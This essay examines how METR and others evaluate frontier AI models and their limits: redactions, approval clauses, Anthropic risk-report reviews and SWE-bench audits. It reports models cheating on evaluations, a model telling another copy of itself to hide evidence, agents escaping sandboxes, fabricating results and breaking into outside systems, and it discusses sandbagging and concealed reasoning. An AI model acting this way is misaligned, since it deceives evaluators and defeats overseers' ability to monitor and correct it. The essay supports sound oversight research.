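METR published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had given outside evaluators early versions of the model and given some evaluators access to its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, who heads METR, crediting this access and better methods for "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". In the same article, she said the world was not on track to safely handle the models that would follow, so working with OpenAI had not kept her from voicing alarm in public.

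The access gave METR evidence that it could not have obtained from the model's answers alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters that METR could not test itself. METR concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create danger by automating AI research or by letting AI systems survive on their own outside human control.

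METR did not publish everything it had written. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, replied to a reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum, with a list of what METR had removed. As Sato explained, the redactions were:

- further details and the specific language of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

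Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

There is no particular reason to doubt him, but two of the removed items would have helped outsiders check METR's work. METR gave OpenAI the interim report six days before publication, so knowing more about that report might have helped readers see whether anything changed during those six days.

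The wording of the checklist matters because METR relied on the answers. Its next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, summarises similar assurances in a table. OpenAI asserted, for example, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. Readers have to trust that OpenAI answered truthfully and that METR summarised the answers fairly. With the original wording, they could check the summary and might notice a qualification, such as "to the knowledge of the team", limiting OpenAI's assurances.

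That report also contains a real case much like the broken tool in the invented 40-task example. METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were faulty, either because they were ambiguous or because they assumed abilities that METR's software did not give the model. METR identified seven problem tasks. Leaving them out raised its estimate of the model's "time horizon" from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. (The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.)

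METR didn't think the difference affected its risk assessment, and noted that the correction was biased because it had looked for faults only among the failures. METR found and disclosed these errors itself, and correcting them made the model look more capable rather than safer.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: an embarrassing result that OpenAI approved

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, began with a note on independence: "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". The earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report began with the same note.

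OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR started its usual measurement of the time horizon, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests METR would use to score its work.

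The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

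None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it needed most, which is why the interval is so wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating as success had raised the estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of the three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement.

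METR also reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this made it more likely that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The report's most reassuring conclusion therefore depended partly on evidence from the company that benefited from it. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than the finding about cheating, which came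 from METR's own tests.

In a footnote, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve or reject conclusions about safety or risk. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

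An informal understanding works as long as both sides want it to. It is least reliable when a report would seriously harm OpenAI, for example by delaying a launch, because the company's lawyers could then invoke the contract.

### Reports that never appear

OpenAI approved the GPT-5.6 Sol report, in which METR reported that the new model cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not routinely suppress bad news. METR has published other unwelcome findings. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

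Readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports for a company, and the company blocks the two most damaging. The public sees eight reports, several of them critical, and the evaluator can truthfully state in each that the company changed none of the report's conclusions. Readers could not tell from these eight that the other two existed, because they would see the same thing if the evaluator had written only eight.

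We also don't know what OpenAI would do about a far more damaging finding. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which was embarrassing for OpenAI, but METR also wrote that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A conclusion that the model had reached the Critical threshold would have been a much harder test of the informal understanding.

An evaluator can also soften its own text before the company sees it, perhaps without fully noticing. This leaves no redaction to report. METR has some protection because it takes no fees and its reputation depends on being willing to publish bad news, but it also wants access to the next model.

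One partial remedy is to announce every evaluation when the parties sign the agreement, along with the date by which the evaluator expects to publish. The company could still block the report, but people would notice that it was missing, and journalists and regulators could ask why.

### DeepSeek and Qwen: testing without the company

METR does not always need a company's permission. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists as of November 2026, it marks 12 as partnerships and three as having "no company involvement". All three cover models from Chinese developers. The latest of these, from 27 June 2025, covers the DeepSeek and Qwen model families. Their developers publish the weights of many of these models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

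METR had no developer to submit these evaluations to, so it could publish whatever it found. Other researchers could download the same models and repeat the tests. That ability to check is better than any promise to limit edits, because readers who doubt the results don't have to trust METR or the developer.

In exchange, METR gave up what it gained from its partnership with OpenAI. It had no assurance checklist and no account of how the developers had trained the models or what problems had come up in internal use. METR tests models this way only after their release, so the tests would not reveal whether a developer was already using a stronger model internally.

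How much this matters depends on what is being evaluated. An evaluator can test whether a released model helps users write malicious software by trying it, and loses little by working independently of the developer. But METR is mainly concerned with dangers that can arise before release, such as AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. Only the developer can provide evidence about those dangers, so METR has to negotiate for it and accept some restrictions in return.

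### The Frontier Risk Report

METR used a different arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to private information about how they used and controlled these models. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements for this pilot.

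METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then choose which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's posts on X, which appear in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

This is a clear improvement on the approval clause in OpenAI's contract, which would have let OpenAI have conclusions it disliked deleted. A company could not do that here, but it could still withhold the facts behind a conclusion. Readers would then see a claim about risk without the evidence they needed to judge it. Readers also don't see the private reports, in which METR could discuss one company's weaknesses directly.

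METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. METR is judging its own work here, but few other evaluators have had comparable access to four competing developers.

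The report also listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies run them, and others had fabricated results or hidden what they had done. Companies would rather not see such a list published, so the four evidently allowed METR to disclose a fair amount. Readers can't tell how many incidents the companies kept private, or whether those were worse. The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

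### Investigations after an incident

An investigation of a known incident is harder to suppress, since the public is already waiting for an explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR examined what the agents had done and published its findings in August.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account on an Italian website, describes the terms. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers of the GPT-5 report had learned about the specific redactions from a forum comment. METR obtained similar terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section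 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

METR had unusually rich evidence, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board on which the agents communicated and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR did not see before publication. Readers could therefore compare two accounts of the same events, although OpenAI had supplied the evidence for METR's account.

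However, METR covered only 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. It did not examine earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's investigation and repairs. Readers could learn a lot about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Limits on scope can keep a subject out of a report as effectively as redaction, and they attract less attention because there is no deleted text to disclose.

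One commenter on LessWrong praised METR's work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* but blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested making this compulsory for serious incidents. The comparison is apt because an airline doesn't choose which weeks of its records the NTSB may examine. But METR lacks the NTSB's legal powers. It can only refuse a bad offer, and the public might then get only OpenAI's account.

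Anthropic's incidents led to a similar arrangement. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three cases. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts.

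That search had missed some transcripts. In August, before METR had published anything about the incidents, Anthropic's staff found the transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also traced the discovery to the preparations for METR.

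Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many unknown ones the search would miss. Anthropic was also relying on its own model to look for misconduct by related models. An outside investigator could test the search by reading a random sample of the transcripts it had cleared.

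Anthropic announced in the same post that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR had argued in July that such investigations should establish, among other things, which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates contained no report on the Anthropic incidents. The list also omits the Frontier Risk Report, so this is only weak evidence that METR had not yet published a report on the incidents. Because Anthropic announced the agreement in advance, anyone can ask both organisations what became of it.

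## Anthropic and METR: outside review of a developer's risk report

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Anthropic presents its evidence and argument, and METR looks for weak points, asks for missing information and publishes its criticisms. This is technical peer review, but METR could read internal material that a journal's reviewers would rarely see.

### The pilot report of 2025

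Anthropic wrote its first such report as practice for obligations it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It announced the report, which covers sabotage by AI models, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps to train its successor could poison the training data. Anthropic examined nine ways that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 could lead to catastrophe and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

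It relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying them out, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

The review took about ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). From 20 August 2025, a small METR team had the full risk report, the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions, and a channel for asking Anthropic's staff questions. It also received sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. Anthropic let the team talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

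Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a parallel internal review, which Anthropic published along with METR's. METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could see which weaknesses Anthropic's staff had noticed.

### A question that changed the report

METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. This time METR published the questions but not the answers.

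One item was a request for Anthropic to confirm that it had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave these thoughts out of its chain of thought without giving up the behaviour, which would make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

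Readers could not have discovered this mistake from the public text. But the episode gives some reason to doubt the answers that METR did not follow up on, because Anthropic's first answer was unreliable, apparently through an honest mistake, and METR requested further details on only five subjects.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist. One interview is too few to reveal much, but the method is good because a company that wanted to mislead METR would have to worry about what its staff might say. METR had also requested that employees be able to read the company's answers so that they could notice false ones.

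### Agreement, disagreement and redactions

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was about how much Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic had argued that the model could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that some harmful decisions might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. For example, a model could learn during training to recognise a test and behave well without writing out any reasoning. METR considered this unlikely to lead to significant sabotage, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but thought Anthropic had been overconfident.

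METR judged the redactions on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its public reasons were justified
- whether it had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's
- whether the missing material mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had removed technical details, such as how it trains models and filters training data, and marked each cut where it occurred. METR found the cuts reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted passages on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. In the final version, Anthropic added some details about Opus 4.1 and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR agreed that the estimate itself should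 stay secret, though it had been unable to verify the estimate directly.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that was already available to the public. METR's official review began the next day, so it could not influence the decision to release the model.

METR received the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. It asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the February version and a second review for the March version. It recommended reading the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Because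 both reviews are public, readers can see which objections the revision resolved, which readers of most journals can't do.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to look for bad behaviour. METR expected that models could recognise these as artificial and behave differently in real use, so it wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened. METR had also recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. If Anthropic's tests had missed milder misbehaviour, they might have missed worse misbehaviour too. These concerns left METR uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the tests.

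The private correspondence sometimes eased one of METR's concerns while raising another. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

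METR found all five of Anthropic's redactions defensible, but thought that one of the redacted passages contained some information Anthropic could have published with little downside. It also suggested a more accurate label for another redaction, which Anthropic had attributed to "public safety reasons" although the passage also concerned the company's operational security.

METR dropped some of its objections in response to Anthropic's revision. In the February version, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR replied that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages too. After reading the March version, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim. Its objection about artificial scenarios remained because answering it would have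 required new experiments.

### Sixteen survey answers: from objection to correction

One criticism in the February review led to a corrected sentence in May. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of the usual tests for them to settle this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote in the sabotage risk report that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

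METR compared this with Anthropic's earlier technical description of the model, in which three participants had at first called it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five.

In March, METR began reviewing part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document that used the same survey. This time METR received the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, although Anthropic had written, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR's original review classed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer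 as a no.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR proposed a more accurate sentence, which would say that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to clarify the point in a revised report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since the employees had answered a question about modest ones.

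The corrected sentence is accurate, but the survey remains weak evidence because the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, to clarify what they meant, but those who gave reassuring answers could have misunderstood the question just as easily. The survey's title and introduction made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level, which may have nudged people towards saying no.

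The number of objections fell after each revision. The table gives METR's own figures for the pilot, and counts from its published lists for the other two:

| Report | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Section on automated R&D | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

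METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and "critical" if it probably affects that conclusion. Its published lists contain no critical issues. A falling count of issues means that the argument has improved, which is the purpose of peer review, but it is little evidence about the model. For example, Anthropic could remove the "modest" issue by adding one word to its report.

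### A weak case for a conclusion that may be right

In the May review, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". If METR had relied only on that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science.

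METR therefore separates criticism of a developer's case from an independent assessment of the risk. A reviewer criticising a case asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An evaluator making an independent assessment decides which dangers to examine, gathers evidence and reaches its own conclusion. METR sees a need for both, and its Frontier Risk Report on four developers is an independent assessment.

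Criticizing a developer's report takes a reviewer less work than writing one, because the developer runs the experiments and writes the first draft. The developer also has to state its reasoning, which gives its own employees something definite to challenge. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the questions. A good reviewer can point out a missing one, as METR did when it noted that AI could greatly speed up AI research even if people still set the direction. But METR did not estimate how large that risk was. It also did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement does not extend to them.

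The months of public use provided useful evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. If METR had completed the same review before the launch, it might have had to report that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low. A developer that relies on evidence from after release to fill gaps in its argument finds out whether the risk was low only after taking it.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss: advice on the method before release

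OpenAI arranged a narrower review in 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it for harmful purposes, so OpenAI first retrained gpt-oss this way itself to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR and other outside experts commented on the method.

OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

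The review was better timed than the one for Opus 4.6, because OpenAI could still change its experiments before the release. This matters more for an open-weight model because nobody can recall downloaded copies. But the reviewers were advising on a method, so the figures don't show whether they considered the release safe. The count also gives a clearer sentence the same weight as a new experiment. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are more useful to outsiders in this respect, because they include the objections themselves and a verdict on each main claim.

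### Evidence that readers cannot see

A serious objection to these reviews is that they can make readers more confident in a claim without showing them any more evidence for it. A developer can keep the facts behind a claim private but show them to a respected reviewer, who publishes a favourable verdict and may have had no way to check those facts.

The effective compute estimate in the pilot report comes close to this. Anthropic calculated it, METR could not directly verify it, and the public learned only that METR had received it. METR's agreement that the low risk also applied to Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information. A reader who distrusts Anthropic has little reason to accept that conclusion just because METR agrees with it.

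METR responds by marking the places where private evidence influenced its opinion and stating whether any redaction was important to its conclusions. In the Opus 4.6 reviews it also labelled several issues as "resolved by private correspondence". These labels let a sceptical reader set aside the conclusions that depend on secret facts and keep the rest. For example, METR's agreement in the May review rested substantially on its own tests and on public experience with the model. Its criticism of the survey needs no private evidence, because readers can see for themselves that "less than 50%" is a poor way to establish that something is very unlikely.

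A label does not supply the missing evidence, though. In February, METR questioned why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, but readers never learned the explanation. Readers did learn Anthropic's answer in another case, where it had reported, without giving the score, that Opus 4.6 performed too poorly on a test of rare, deliberate failures for the result to be useful. Anthropic told METR that the performance was low, METR published this, and Anthropic added information to the March version. A reviewer can reduce the laundering problem by pressing the company to publish such answers wherever secrecy isn't essential.

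METR also had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and acknowledged that its procedure would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. The label "based on non-public evidence" covers both documents that METR examined and statements that it accepted on trust. Separate labels would help readers more.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

None of these reviews was compulsory under the current rule. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company promises a full outside review of a risk report only if both of these conditions hold:

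- The report covers a "highly capable" model. This means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress that has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI policy, called the first condition a very high bar. The second condition is based on the assumption that an outside reviewer is less necessary when the public text is nearly complete. The pilot review gives a reason to doubt that assumption. METR found the problem with training pressure by questioning Anthropic's answer to a checklist, an answer that a reader of an unredacted report would not have seen.

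Since version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that helps to choose its board, can also request a public or private review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested a review of that report and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does contain a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. A model may find errors that people miss, but it can't independently review whether models like itself are trustworthy.

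Anthropic selects the outside reviewer, but it must consult its board and obtain the Trust's approval. The reviewer needs experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. Neither the organisation nor the individuals who do the work nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships also disqualify these individuals and their superiors, but Anthropic's definition covers only family, romantic partners and people who share a home. Friends and former colleagues can therefore review each other's work, which matters in a field as small as AI safety.

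The reviewer has strong rights on paper. Anthropic may withhold parts of the report only where the law forbids sharing them or to protect its legal rights. It will ask the reviewer to publish the findings, and it places no limits on what the reviewer can say apart from confidential information. The reviewer can also comment on Anthropic's conduct during the review.

### Whether an adverse review can stop anything

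An adverse review cannot block a risk report or the release of a model. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They receive any outside comments available by then, but do not have to wait for them.

The board and the Trust may often review the report without the outside reviewer's comments. The two executives approve the report and then send it to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment, so its comments could arrive about five weeks after the board gets the report. Anthropic wants to move towards having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and may require this later.

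The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case depends largely on marginal risk, for example the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers. A critical review might persuade them to refuse. In other cases, a critical review can affect Anthropic's decision only through pressure from directors, employees, customers or governments. Anthropic also promises a third-party review roughly once a year, but that review covers only whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

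The non-disclosure agreement for the reviews of early 2026 gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication by METR, like the approval clause that OpenAI published. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 reviews to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and disclosed the change. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

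In October 2026, six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what this team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has this level of access so far. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

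The wider access should let METR check more of Anthropic's statements directly, but it does not cover customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. The missing design details could matter for a question on METR's checklist for the pilot, which was whether Opus 4 did enough hidden computation between the words it wrote to plan something without revealing it in its chain of thought. The answer depends partly on the model's design, so METR may still have to take Anthropic's word for it.

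Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because METR can publish its objections but, unlike a banking regulator, cannot order changes.

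## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: errors found after expert checking

Nobody knows how many errors METR missed in Anthropic's risk reports, because nobody has rechecked those reports with more time and better tools. People have rechecked some benchmarks this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and each task has its own scoring rule, so an auditor can return to tasks that experts approved and count the faulty ones.

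### How developers checked SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its creators collected problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the fixes the projects' developers wrote. The model is given a report and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes its own fix, which must pass tests it was not shown.

SWE-bench's tests came from the developers' original fixes, so they could reject a different fix that worked just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such unfair tasks. OpenAI worked with 93 developers who knew Python and had passed an entry test based on 50 tasks its own engineers had labelled. Three developers examined each of 1,699 tasks and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the problem description was and how prone the tests were to rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI dropped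 any task that received a 2 or 3 from at least one developer.

OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in this way and chose 500 of the rest, which became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, run with the best software around it, solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the unfair tasks had made the model look weaker than it was.

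This is stricter than most peer review, since three people looked at every task and any one of them could reject it. Before the later audit, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. It relied on the three developers' ratings and on the projects' maintainers having accepted every original fix. But maintainers only have to decide whether a fix works, not whether its tests would be fair to someone who solved the problem differently.

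### The 2026 audit: 82 flawed tasks out of 500

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six percentage points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

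In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the model wrote its fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the task description, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because it had chosen another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One original fix dealt with three separate problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

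These percentages refer to the 138 audited tasks. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, the audit established that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) were flawed. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark (which would give 297 flawed tasks) because OpenAI audited the tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common in that group.

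The true share could still be higher than 16.4%. Tests that are too lenient let a model pass with an incomplete fix, and an audit of failures would mostly miss them. It could also miss an unfair task that o3 solved from memory, since the projects are public and many AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning identified the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

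Unfair tests lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. If the 82 tasks had no fair solution, a model could score at most 418 out of 500 (83.6%) without memorised answers, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Small improvements at that level were very weak evidence of which model was the better programmer.

The 2024 review still removed most of the bad tasks. It rejected about 1,160 of the 1,699 tasks and kept 539. If 16.4% of those 539 were flawed, the reviewers missed about 88 bad tasks, so they caught at most 93%. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI admitted that the filter was likely overzealous and rejected some good tasks. The two reviews also used somewhat different criteria. Even if the reviewers caught around nine in ten bad tasks, about one in six of the tasks they kept was flawed, because so many of the original tasks were bad.

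OpenAI had a reason to blame the benchmark, since its own models' scores had stalled. But it had also helped to create the benchmark, and readers can check whether the tests in the tasks it cited are unfair.

### SWE-bench Pro: the recommended replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in the year it audited that benchmark too. An automated filter went through all 731 public tasks, including models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two further reviews of the flagged tasks:

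- AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and it retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

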